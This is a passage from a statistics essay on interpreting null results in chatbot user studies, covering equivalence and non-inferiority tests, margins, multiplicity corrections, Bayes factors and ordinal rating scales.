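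The paper gives no test statistics, p-values or confidence intervals for these null comparisons, only a chart in which the ratings overlap. It reports p-values only for two exploratory correlations. One of these suggests that some people did notice a difference, because participants who used AI more often tended to rank the 30-billion model higher for intelligence (r = −.62, p = .005, where a lower number is a better rank).

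With 19 participants, a paired t-test has 80% power only when d_z is about 0.68 or more, even for a single comparison. If the ratings varied as much from person to person as those of A and D, a d_z of 0.68 would be a difference of 0.9 points, so the study could easily have missed a preference of half a point.

"Diminishing returns" is also a stronger claim than "no significant preference". It means the step from 8 to 30 billion parameters helped less than the step from 4 to 8 billion. To test this, the researchers would have to subtract one gain from the other for each participant. If the deviations for all three models have the same variance, v, the difference between two models has a variance of 2v. The difference between the two gains counts the 8-billion model twice, so its variance is v + 4v + v, or 6v. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.7 times as large, which makes it much harder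 to estimate with 19 people.

Each model also had its own face colour, which was the same for every participant. If people preferred the smallest model's colour, that could have hidden an advantage of the largest model, and recruiting more participants wouldn't have helped. Volf and Frederiksen acknowledge this and recommend using one colour or varying the pairing of colours and models.

The paper also sensibly warns against concluding that small models are generally equivalent to large ones, since longer conversations or practical tasks might reveal differences. But it still treats the ratings as evidence that small models do about as well in two-minute chats, and it would need confidence intervals to support that.

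### "Parity" among chat platforms

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed AI chat users and compared their satisfaction with seven platforms on a 5-point scale. A rank-based overall test found a significant difference (p = .012), but none of the 21 pairwise comparisons was significant at the Bonferroni threshold of .0024. The paper reports "satisfaction parity" among Claude (3.80), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78).

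Most respondents used more than one platform and rated each one they used, so the comparison included 378 ratings from at most 237 people. The paper describes this as a within-subjects design, but both of its tests, Kruskal-Wallis and Mann-Whitney, assume that every rating comes from a different person. Krishnamachari calls this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. It often makes results look too significant, but here it may have made them look less significant than they should, because the tests couldn't adjust for how generous each person who rated two platforms was overall.

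The printed means and standard deviations allow a rough check of the parity claim. If we treat the ratings as separate groups, as the paper does, the 95% interval for Claude's lead over ChatGPT is about −0.33 to 0.37 points. This makes a gap of half a point unlikely, but the interval includes gaps as large as ChatGPT's observed 0.27-point lead over Gemini.

Awan and colleagues don't treat every non-significant pair as equal. ChatGPT's 0.83-point lead over Llama also failed the corrected threshold (p = .004), yet they attribute the significant overall test to Llama's low ratings. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on the size of the gap, since the corrected tests found no significant difference between ChatGPT and Llama, Claude or DeepSeek.

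The paper also claims, with less support, that paying for a subscription does not meaningfully increase satisfaction. The evidence is that free users of ChatGPT averaged 3.72 and paying users 3.87 (p = .358), with 69 people in each group. If both groups' ratings varied as much as ChatGPT users' ratings did overall, the interval for the difference is about −0.22 to 0.52, so paying users could be half a point more satisfied.

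### Empathetic robots and volunteering

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a social agent can make people more willing to help someone else. Sixty participants read about a fictional woman in difficulty and discussed her with either a physical robot or a voice chatbot, which had either an empathetic or a neutral tone. Each participant met only one of the four agents, so there were 15 people per condition. Participants then stated how many hours they would volunteer.

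| Agent | Mean hours | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic robot | 3.4 | 2.97 |
| Neutral robot | 4.0 | 2.93 |
| Empathetic chatbot | 4.6 | 2.03 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.0 | 3.00 |

The paper reports F(3, 26) = 0.341 and p = .796. Those degrees of freedom fit 30 participants in four groups, but 60 participants would give 3 and 56. Recalculating from the printed figures with 15 people per group gives F = 0.96 and p = .42, which is still far from significant.

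The intervals are wide. Averaged over robot and chatbot, people who met an empathetic agent offered to volunteer 0.5 hours more than those who met a neutral one, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.9. The overall average was 3.75 hours, so the data are compatible with an empathetic tone increasing volunteering by about half. The interval for a physical robot's advantage over a chatbot was −1.5 to 1.3 hours.

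Darwesh and colleagues note that 60 participants may have been too few to detect subtle differences, which undermines their claim that the results "challenge earlier studies" on the importance of a physical body. A study challenges an earlier finding if its confidence interval excludes the effect found earlier, and these intervals exclude very little.

### How often researchers make this mistake

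Most counts of this error come from psychology. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant result in their discussion sections. The articles came from ten journals and were published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of such articles treated a non-significant result as showing no effect, and that only about 5% explicitly discussed the possibility that the effect existed but the study had missed it. Three earlier studies found rates of 38%, 63% and 72%.

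The 81% depends on some strict coding decisions. Murphy and colleagues counted statements such as "the groups were similar" as misreadings, although two of the earlier studies had accepted them. Two coders agreed in 79% of cases on whether a statement was a misreading. If an article contained several statements about non-significant results, they picked the most revealing one, which was often incorrect. The figure is therefore closer to the share of articles that make the mistake at least once than to the share of null results that researchers misread.

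Researchers also make this mistake when checking that groups or materials are matched on a characteristic. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found 58 articles in *Brain & Language* that used significance tests for this check, and 47 of them took a non-significant result to mean that the groups or materials were equal. A chatbot study could do the same by reporting that its groups "did not differ" in experience with AI (p > .05). With small groups, such a test would miss fairly large imbalances. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend reporting the size of any imbalance and including the characteristic in the main analysis.

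In *The Continued Prevalence of Dichotomous Inferences at CHI*, Besançon and Dragicevic (2019) examined nine years of papers from CHI, a human–computer interaction conference. They found no sign that methodologists' warnings had reduced the practice of sorting evidence into sufficient and insufficient, usually by significance. This practice leads people to read "not significant" as "no difference", but their finding doesn't measure how often that happens.

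A reader of the original study can check "there was no difference" against the data, but someone who sees the claim three citations later probably won't. A commenter on Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) argued that the wording doesn't matter because scientists can interpret clearly reported statistics for themselves. Jakub Tomek, whose work the article covers, replied that later papers repeat the claim without the numbers.

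### Power calculated from the observed difference

Researchers with a non-significant result sometimes calculate power from the observed difference, hoping to learn whether the study was too small or the difference is negligible. They reason that if this "observed power" is high and the result is non-significant, the chatbots are probably equal.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show why this can't work. Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error, and let Z be a draw from the standard bell curve. In a large sample, with a significance level of .05,

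observed power = P(Z > 1.96 − z) + P(Z < −1.96 − z)

The only quantity in this formula that comes from the data is z, which also determines the p-value. Observed power is therefore the p-value on a different scale. This also holds for the paired t-tests in the invented study.

| Pair | p | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| A − D | .006 | 82% |
| A − C | .013 | 73% |
| B − D | .073 | 44% |
| A − B | .155 | 29% |
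| B − C | .161 | 28% |
| C − D | .617 | 8% |

A clearly non-significant result therefore never has high observed power, and using observed power to compare two non-significant results gives absurd answers. B − D has higher observed power than C − D, which would make the case for equality stronger for B and D than for C and D, even though the evidence against equality is much stronger for B and D.

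A subtler version of this mistake is to conclude from a non-significant result that the true difference is probably smaller than the smallest difference the study had a good chance of detecting. For A and B, the study had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.60 points, but the interval extends to 0.72, so the data don't rule out a lead for A of more than 0.60. The 0.60 describes what the study could detect before anyone had seen the ratings. Once the ratings are in, the interval is the better guide because it also uses the observed difference.

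Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) accepts this criticism for a single null result but objects to banning all power calculations after a study. A study's true power depends on the true difference, which is just as uncertain when researchers use an earlier study to plan a new one. The post also defends comparing average power with the share of significant results across many studies. If a set of low-power studies reports almost only significant results, some non-significant ones have probably gone unpublished. Both points are good, but neither helps interpret a single comparison. For B − D, the 95% interval for the difference includes values that would give the study anything from 5% to 97% power.

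### When a null result is informative

A null result is informative when the confidence interval excludes every difference that would matter. Suppose that a difference of half a point would matter in the invented study. The interval for C − D extends 0.61 points either side of the observed difference, so even if C and D had received the same average rating, it would have run from −0.61 to 0.61. Given how much the 24 participants disagreed about the two chatbots, no observed difference could have shown at this level of confidence that C and D are within half a point of each other.

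Larger studies can provide evidence that a difference is small. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2026) tested whether participants behave differently when they know what the researchers hope to find. In pooled data from the experiments, which had about 250 people per condition, telling participants that the researchers expected a positive result shifted their responses by 0.04 standard deviations. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from −0.05 to 0.13, which makes even a conventionally small effect of 0.20 very unlikely. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is smaller than a chosen size, or a Bayes factor to weigh the evidence for no effect at all.

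A narrow interval isn't enough if the study never created the difference it was meant to test. The experiments on researchers' expectations did change what participants believed about the hypotheses. But in the study by Darwesh and colleagues, participants rated the neutral agents slightly higher for empathy than the empathetic ones. The two tones may have been too similar to have different effects. If so, even a precise null result would have revealed little about empathy.

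### When the outcome is harm

Misreading a null result is more dangerous when the outcome is harm. Suppose each of the 24 participants asks two chatbots for medical advice. D gives dangerous advice to five of them and A gives it to none. An exact paired test uses only the five people for whom the chatbots differed. If the chatbots were equally risky, the probability that the same chatbot would give the dangerous advice in all five cases would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, so p = .0625. The difference is non-significant, even though D gave dangerous advice to about a fifth of the participants. With a Bonferroni correction for six pairs, the difference would still be non-significant if D gave dangerous advice to seven of the 24 and A to none.

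A small study that finds no harm gives only weak reassurance. If a share p of users would receive dangerous advice, the chance that none of 24 participants does is (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. *Missing data as data* describes a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on p at 3/n when none of n people has had the problem. For 24 participants, this gives 12.5%, close to the exact figure.

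Altman and Bland argue that it is usually reasonable not to adopt a new treatment without positive evidence that it works, but that a lack of evidence of harm is a much weaker reason to ignore a possible danger. Hoenig and Heisey point out that many people want the burden of proof reversed for product safety, so that a product must be shown to be safe. The usual null hypothesis of no effect instead favors the product, because the easiest way to avoid rejecting it is to run a small or careless study.

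Someone who wants to call a chatbot safe should instead assume it is too risky and collect enough data to reject that assumption. If the highest acceptable rate of dangerous advice is 1%, this takes about 300 participants, even if the chatbot gives none of them dangerous advice.

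## How can a study show that two chatbots are equivalent?

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that two chatbots differ by enough to matter. The researcher has to collect enough data to reject that assumption, so a small or careless study is usually inconclusive instead of leading to a claim that the chatbots are the same.

No study can show that two chatbots differ by exactly zero, so "equivalent" always means equivalent to within some margin. The researcher has to fix this equivalence margin in advance, as the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The examples below use half a point on the 7-point scale.

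### Two one-sided tests

A could differ from B by more than the margin in two ways, by being at least half a point better or at least half a point worse. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) tests each possibility separately and declares the chatbots equivalent only if it rejects both. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, gives the t statistics for paired data, which are the usual one with the margin added or subtracted:

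t_lower = (mean difference + margin) / standard error

t_upper = (mean difference − margin) / standard error

The standard error is again the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. With 24 participants and a significance level of .05, t_lower has to be at least 1.71 and t_upper at most −1.71. (The threshold is lower than the usual 2.07 because each test looks in only one direction.)

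| Pair | Mean difference | Standard error | t_lower | t_upper | Larger p | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.92 | −0.98 | .17 | −0.05 to 0.65 |
| C − D | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.20 | −1.18 | .12 | −0.36 to 0.66 |

Both pairs pass the lower test and fail the upper one, so the study rules out that A is half a point worse than B, but not that A is half a point better. The same goes for C and D. Equivalence requires passing both tests, so papers usually report only the larger p-value.

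The two tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons. The true difference can't be half a point above zero and half a point below it at the same time, so at most one of the two rejections can be wrong, and the chance of that error is at most 5%.

The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. Two chatbots are equivalent at the .05 level if the whole interval lies inside the margin, here between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail.

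The 90% interval for C − D is too wide to fit inside the margin whatever the observed difference, and so is the 95% interval. Lakens warns that this may leave a small study with no chance of showing equivalence.

### Four possible results

A researcher can run both kinds of test on the same data, and the results can combine in four ways. The first two rows of the table show hypothetical larger studies in which the differences have a standard deviation of 1.00.

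| Comparison | Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference from zero | Equivalence within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 participants | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.22 | Not shown | Shown |
| 400 participants | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Shown | Shown |
| A − D, 24 participants | 0.80 | 0.25 to 1.35 | 0.34 to 1.26 | Shown | Not shown |
| A − B, 24 participants | 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.72 | −0.05 to 0.65 | Not shown | Not shown |

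The results in the second row are compatible. With 400 participants, a study can show both that one chatbot is better and that the difference is too small to matter.

A − B, B − C, B − D and C − D belong in the last row, where the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson (2017), in *Conditional Equivalence Testing*, propose making this outcome an official category. The researcher tests for a difference first and, if that test isn't significant, tests for equivalence. The overall result is positive (a difference), negative (equivalence) or inconclusive (neither). They point out that the interval should still be reported with the label, because a positive result like the one with 400 participants is much more like a negative result than a large effect.

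A significant difference may also be too small to matter. A is significantly better than D, but the confidence interval starts at 0.25, so A's true lead could be below the margin of half a point. *REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter rule that compares the interval only with the margin. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the researcher accepts that the difference is negligible. If the whole interval lies outside, the researcher rejects that conclusion. Otherwise, the researcher remains agnostic. With 95% intervals and a half-point margin, the researcher would remain agnostic about all six pairs in the invented study.

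### Is the cheaper model no worse?

Companies often want to know whether they can switch to a cheaper model without annoying users. Krishnamachari lists "same performance but cheaper" among the standard kinds of claim in computing papers. To support it, the researcher only has to rule out that the cheaper model is worse by more than the margin, since it would be fine if the model were better. This one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test.

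Suppose C is the cheap model and D the expensive one. Only the lower test is then needed, and it gave t = 2.20 and p = .019, so C is non-inferior to D even though the study couldn't show that the two are equivalent. C might still be better than D by more than half a point, but that is no reason to keep paying for D.

If D were the cheap model, the researcher would need the upper test instead, which gave p = .12. The study could not rule out that switching to D lowers users' ratings by more than half a point. The researcher therefore has to decide which direction matters before seeing the ratings.

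Quality can decline gradually over a series of non-inferiority tests. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot with one that is 0.4 points worse, then replaces that one with a third that is 0.4 points worse again. Each replacement could pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points, but the third chatbot is 0.8 points worse than the first. The company can avoid this by comparing each new chatbot with the original as well as with its predecessor.

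### Where the margin comes from

The value of an equivalence claim depends on its margin, because almost any two chatbots are equivalent to within three points on a 7-point scale. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review by Marshall and colleagues of 122 psychology studies that used equivalence tests. Only 23 studies justified the margin. Another 51 described it clearly without justifying it, 40 described it vaguely, and 8 neither described nor justified it.

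The most convincing margin for a chatbot study is the smallest rating gap that users would notice. To estimate it, researchers could ask participants in an earlier study to rate two chatbots and then say whether one was about the same as the other, slightly better or much better. The average rating gap among those who answered "slightly better" estimates the margin. Medical researchers set margins in a similar way, by finding the smallest change in a score that patients report as an improvement.

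Costs can also determine the margin. The company may accept a loss of 0.5 points if the cheaper model saves a lot of money, but only 0.2 if it saves little. The margin is therefore specific to one decision, and another company could reasonably choose a different one.

A non-inferiority margin has to be smaller than the benefit that the current chatbot is known to provide, so earlier data can set an upper limit on the margin. Suppose the current chatbot beats an ordinary search page by 0.4 points. With a margin of 0.5, a new chatbot could be worse than the search page and still count as "no worse" than the current one.

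For researchers with no such information, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the study has enough participants to examine. With 24 participants and 80% power, this gives a margin of 0.62 points for A and B and 0.89 for C and D. The margin reflects what the study can do, but it is wider for smaller studies. Lakens accepts that such a margin can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. A margin based on how many participants the researcher could afford is hard to defend for a chatbot that people will use.

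Reviewers may still judge a margin too wide even if it was fixed in advance. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes two trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, as a replacement for warfarin. Both trials showed non-inferiority within the planned margin of two percentage points. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration later judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

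### Margins in standard deviations

Researchers who don't know how many points on their scale would matter sometimes set the margin in standard deviations. For a paired comparison, they might call two chatbots equivalent if d_z is between −0.5 and 0.5. This makes studies that use different scales easier to compare, but it has an odd effect in the invented study.

A margin of d_z = 0.5 equals 0.50 points for A and B but 0.72 points for C and D, because participants disagreed more about C and D. The 90% interval for C − D, −0.36 to 0.66, now fits inside the margin (p = .032), so C and D count as equivalent. A and B still fail, although their narrower interval means that their difference was estimated more precisely. C and D pass simply because their ratings varied more, which widened the margin. Participants who clicked at random would widen it further.

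Researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the sample, so the margin in points changes from study to study. Izbicki and colleagues quote later advice from Lakens that, for this reason, fields should set their smallest effects of interest in raw units.

It is also easy to make mistakes when converting between units. An example in *Equivalence Tests* uses a replication of a study on whether organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The guide converts the margin of 0.48 standard deviations to 0.384 points on a 7-point scale, but with the printed standard deviation of 0.894, it should be 0.43 points. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since the two groups were equivalent even within the smaller margin (p = .004).

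### Choosing the margin after seeing the results

The 90% interval for A − B ends at 0.65. A researcher who sees this and then chooses a margin of 0.7 can claim that A and B are equivalent. The same method works for any pair, even A and D, which differ significantly but are equivalent within 1.3 points. Campbell and Gustafson call this the pathological case. If researchers always set the margin just beyond the end of the interval, the test always finds equivalence, whether or not the chatbots differ. The 5% error rate holds only if the margin doesn't depend on the data.

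The margin can be independent of the data even if nobody wrote it down in advance. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of an inhaled insulin whose sponsor hadn't specified a non-inferiority margin. The regulator accepted the claim of non-inferiority anyway, because insulin trials have a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar and the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.3. Chatbot ratings have no such standard, so a reader can't easily tell whether a margin chosen late was picked on principle or to suit the results.

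European drug regulators have advised that researchers may tighten a planned margin after seeing the results but not loosen it. If the margin was half a point and the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.2, the researcher may say that the difference is below 0.2. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this encourages researchers to plan the widest margin they can and shrink it later. They also cite the statistician Tie-Hua Ng's argument that if a researcher claims the narrowest margin the data support, an identical second study would confirm the claim only about half the time.

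Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, want to replace the fixed margin with the smallest margin within which the data show equivalence. They treat this margin as an upper limit on the size of the true difference. The limit is 0.65 points for A and B and 0.66 for C and D. At the .05 level, the procedure gives a correct limit in at least 95% of studies. Critics object that the corresponding equivalence test can't fail, but Koobs and Koning reply that a limit is more useful to someone making a decision than a yes-or-no answer based on a margin that person may not accept.

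This is a good way to report an equivalence analysis, because a company that cares about a difference of 0.7 points and one that cares about 0.3 can both use the result. But the researcher still can't call the chatbots equivalent unless someone decides how large a difference matters. The guarantee also holds only if the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance. Koobs and Koning show that a researcher who looks at limits for many levels and picks an attractive one needs a different method, which uses a measure of evidence called an e-value and gives wider limits at any single level.

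### How many participants does equivalence take?

If the true difference is zero, the number of participants for a paired equivalence test is approximately

N = (z for the significance level + z for half the permitted failure rate)² / (margin / standard deviation of the differences)²

At the .05 level, the first z is 1.645 because the tests are one-sided. With 80% power, the study has a 20% chance of failing to show equivalence. An unlucky sample can put A too far above B or too far below, and each has a 10% chance, so the second z is 1.28. The top of the formula is (1.645 + 1.28)², or 8.56. As with the ordinary t-test, a small study needs slightly more people than the formula gives, and adding half the square of the first z (1.35) is enough.

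With a margin of half a point, this gives 34.3 + 1.35, or 36 people, for a standard deviation of 1.00, as for A and B, and 71.9 + 1.35, or 74 people, for 1.45, as for C and D. An ordinary test needs 34 people to detect a true difference of half a point with 80% power when the standard deviation is 1.00. If the two chatbots in each pair were exactly equal, the invented study, with 24 people, had slightly more than a 50% chance of showing equivalence for A and B, and about an 8% chance for C and D.

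Assuming a true difference of zero when planning the sample size is optimistic, because people rarely rate two different chatbots exactly the same. The number of participants needed rises steeply as the true difference approaches the equivalence margin.

| True difference | Participants if the standard deviation is 1.00 | Participants if it is 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 87 |
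| 0.2 | 71 | 146 |
| 0.3 | 156 | 326 |

If A's true lead over B is the 0.30 points that the study observed, then A and B are equivalent by the half-point standard, but showing this reliably would take about 156 people. Halving the margin to 0.25 points also increases the number of people needed, from the 36 in the first row to about 139.

A non-inferiority test needs fewer participants than an equivalence test because it can fail on only one side. The second z falls from 1.28 to 0.84, so if the two chatbots are really equal, the study needs 27 people for a standard deviation of 1.00 and 54 for 1.45.

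### Claiming equivalence for more than one pair

With four chatbots, whether to correct the equivalence tests for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. *Multiplicity Corrections in Bioequivalence Trials* (Hofmann, 2012) covers the similar case of a drug company that compares several versions of a medicine with a reference product. The company doesn't need to correct if it aims to show that *all* versions are equivalent to the reference, but it does if it will pick whichever version passes.

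By the same logic, a claim that all four chatbots are equivalent requires all six pairs to pass at the .05 level. If the claim is false, at least one pair truly differs by the margin or more, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing. Requiring the other five to pass as well can only lower the chance of a false claim.

The researcher has to test every pair, because two chatbots that are each equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other. If A is 0.4 points better than B, and B is 0.4 points better than C, both pairs are within the margin, but A and C are 0.8 points apart.

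Showing that all four chatbots are equivalent takes more participants than showing it for one pair, even though it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the four are exactly equal and every pair's differences have a standard deviation of 1.00. With 36 people, each pair has an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, but all six pairs pass only about 40% of the time. An 80% chance that all six pass requires roughly 55 people.

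Claiming equivalence for whichever pairs pass does require a correction, because each of the six tests is a separate opportunity for a false claim. Dividing .05 by six is safe but stricter than necessary. Lauzon and Caffo (2008), in *A Novel and Simple Rule of Thumb for Multiplicity Control*, argued that dividing by one less than the number of groups is enough, which would be three for four chatbots. They considered the case where every pair truly differs by at least the margin, which here is half a point. When the four means are put in order, the three neighbouring pairs might be only just outside the margin, but the other three pairs must be at least a full point apart. They calculated that the chance of declaring such a distant pair equivalent is around one in 10,000 or less, so the correction only needs to cover three pairs.

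This overlooks a worse case, in which A and B are exactly equal, C and D are exactly equal, and A and B differ from C and D by half a point. Two of the six pairs are then equivalent, but the other four (A − C, A − D, B − C and B − D) differ by exactly the margin, where a false claim of equivalence is most likely. With a divisor of three, each of these four has a 1.67% chance of passing, and the chances add up to 6.7%. Röhmel (2011), in *On familywise type I error control for multiplicity in equivalence trials*, showed that the rule allows too many false claims with four or more treatments, though it works for three.

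The original proposers, Caffo and Lauzon, then published a correction with Röhmel, *Correction to "Easy Multiplicity Control in Equivalence Testing Using Two One-Sided Tests"* (2013). The new divisor is k²/4 for k groups, which is four for four chatbots. It is the largest number of pairs that can differ by at least the margin but less than twice the margin. Among any three chatbots, at most two of the three pairs can be in that range. With a margin of half a point, for example, if A is at least half a point above B, and B at least half a point above C, then A is at least a full point above C, which is twice the margin. This limits four chatbots to four such pairs.

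So the threshold for each pair is .05/4, or .0125. With a standard deviation of 1.00 and no true difference, a study needs 53 people for 80% power on one pair, compared with 57 if .05 is divided by six. Davidson and Cribbie (2020), in *A More Powerful Familywise Error Control Procedure for Evaluating Mean Equivalence*, added steps like those in Holm's method, which relax the threshold after the first few pairs have passed. In their simulations with 4, 7 or 10 separate groups, this increased power and kept the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. The invented study still wouldn't show that any pair is equivalent, because its smallest equivalence p-value is .12 before any correction.

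### Bayes factors

Bayesian methods can also provide evidence that two chatbots are equal. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of equality means that the data are four times as probable if the chatbots are equal as they are under the alternative.

The researcher has to specify how large a difference to expect under the alternative, or the alternative wouldn't predict anything about the data. This expectation is called a prior. *A tutorial on generalizing the default Bayesian t-test via posterior sampling* (2018) explains the usual Bayes factor for paired data, which compares a d_z of exactly zero with a d_z drawn from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails. The scale, r, sets the width of the curve so that half of the probability lies between −r and r. Once the researcher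 has chosen r, the Bayes factor depends only on the t statistic and the number of participants.

For C and D, t is 0.51 with 24 participants. The result under two scales is:

| Scale of the prior, r | Half of the expected gaps are larger than | Bayes factor in favour of equality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 1.02 points | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 points | 1.8 |

The scale of the first prior is a common default in statistics programs. In 2017, Campbell and Gustafson named four journals that accepted studies before the data were in and used Bayes factors as a standard of evidence. Two asked for a Bayes factor of at least 3, and two for at least 6. By the lower standard, the same ratings mean that C and D count as equal under the first prior, but the study is inconclusive under the second.

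The main reason is that the default prior gives even odds that C and D differ by more than a full point. The observed gap of 0.15 makes such large differences unlikely, so this prior predicts the data poorly compared with equality. Differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points fit the data about as well as zero does, and the second prior, which puts more weight on such differences, predicts the data nearly as well as equality. Widening the default prior further would increase the support for equality without limit.

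Critics often object that a Bayes factor depends on the prior, a serious objection for small chatbot studies. Defenders reply that the prior lets researchers use what they know. *Informed Bayesian T-Tests* (2017) gives a formula that works with any proper prior for the standardised difference, so a researcher could base the prior on gaps between earlier chatbots. This is a good answer when such data exist, but it doesn't justify using a program's default prior and reporting "moderate evidence for no difference" without stating the alternative hypothesis. Translating the prior into points, as in the table, lets readers judge whether it is reasonable. The researcher should choose the prior before seeing the ratings, just like a margin, and report how the result changes under a few others.

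Unlike TOST, the default Bayes factor tests whether the difference is exactly zero, but a company usually wants to know whether it is less than half a point.

### The probability that the difference is small

A researcher can answer the company's question directly with a Bayesian analysis. The analysis combines the prior with the data into a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each possible difference is. The researcher then adds up the probability of all differences between −0.5 and 0.5.

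If the prior treats all differences as equally plausible, the posterior probability that C and D are within half a point of each other is 86%, and for A and B it is 83%. Subtracting the two one-sided TOST p-values from 1 gives the same probability. For C and D, that is 1 − .12 − .02 = .86.

The probability is higher if the researcher expected a small difference before seeing the data. For example, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points gives a 68% probability that the true difference is within half a point. With that prior, the posterior probability for C and D would be about 93%. Changing the prior affects this probability less than it affected the Bayes factor.

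A company might switch models at a probability of 86% if a wrong choice would do little harm. A researcher who wants a firm rule can require a higher probability, such as 95%, or use the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), another name for the range inside the margin. In the ROPE procedure that *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) describes, the researcher finds the interval containing the most probable values, often 95% of the posterior, and accepts equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the region. With a flat prior, the interval for C and D runs from −0.46 to 0.76. Part of it lies outside the region, so the researcher can't accept that C and D are equivalent.

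Statisticians have argued about which approach is best. Linde and colleagues compared TOST, the ROPE rule and a Bayes factor that tests whether the difference lies inside the margin in a simulation study, and recommended the Bayes factor. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations with the three methods adjusted to have the same false positive rate, and found that the methods missed true equivalence almost equally often. Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, replied that they had compared the methods at the thresholds researchers typically use, where the Bayes factor had more power but also more false positives.

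Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from a more lenient threshold. A researcher with 24 participants can't make up for having too little data by switching methods. TOST suits someone who has to limit how often they falsely claim equivalence, while a posterior probability suits someone who has to make a single decision and can say how bad a mistake would be.

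## Do five- and seven-point ratings need different tests?

A t-test subtracts one rating from another and averages the differences, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 6 to 7. Statisticians call these ratings ordinal data because participants choose from a few ordered categories, which they may not see as equally spaced. Some people give a 7 to anything they like, while others save it for something exceptional.

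Researchers disagree about how to analyse five- and seven-point ratings. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference. The papers used 54 paired t-tests and 61 Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to compare two conditions rated by the same people. Only eight analyses used a model designed for repeated ordinal ratings.

### What the top of the scale does to a difference

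The invented study has so far allowed ratings between the points of the scale, as it must for 24 ratings to average exactly 5.60. Suppose its figures instead describe participants' opinions, and each person picks the nearest whole number, with every opinion above 6.5 becoming a 7. If opinions are bell-shaped and the person effects have a variance of 1.0, we would expect A's average rating to be 5.53 and D's to be 4.76. A's lead shrinks from 0.80 to 0.77, which hardly matters.

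The effect is larger when ratings bunch at the top. If everyone's opinion of every chatbot were 1.2 points higher, about 60% of A's ratings would be 7s. A's lead would still be 0.80 in opinion but only 0.63 in ratings.

The order can reverse if people disagree more about one chatbot than about another. Suppose opinions of chatbot A average 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and opinions of chatbot B average 6.4 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Ratings can't go above 7 but can go as low as 1, so the wider spread of opinions about B would pull its average rating down to 5.95, compared with 6.17 for A. Syiem and Velloso cite a 2018 paper by Liddell and Kruschke, who showed that treating ordinal ratings as distances can produce false positives, missed differences and reversals like this one.

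The reversal is a mistake if a researcher wants to know which chatbot people like more on average, but not if a company wants the chatbot with the higher average rating. Nobody can observe the underlying opinions directly, so any statement about them relies on a model.

### Single questions and averaged scales

A questionnaire may measure helpfulness with one question or average several related ones. The average of five 7-point questions has 31 possible values, so it is much closer to a continuous measurement than a single rating is. Averaging also reduces the noise from any single question. It doesn't remove the ceiling, because someone who answers 7 to all five questions can't give a higher rating.

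Syiem and Velloso say researchers largely agree that t-tests and similar methods don't suit single questions, and disagree mainly about averages of several questions. Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, describe a more divided literature. They cite Norman, who argued in 2010 that such tests are robust enough for ratings even in small samples. They also cite Harpe, who suggested in 2015 that researchers can generally treat answers to a single question as continuous if the question has at least five numbered categories. Liddell and Kruschke, however, found problems even with averages of several questions.

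### How well t-tests hold up

A paired t-test needs the *average difference* to be roughly bell-shaped over repeated studies, which is a weaker requirement than bell-shaped ratings. Averaging 24 differences brings the distribution closer to that shape. Subtracting one rating from the other also helps, because if people rate two chatbots in the same way, the differences are symmetric around zero even when both sets of ratings bunch at the top of the scale.

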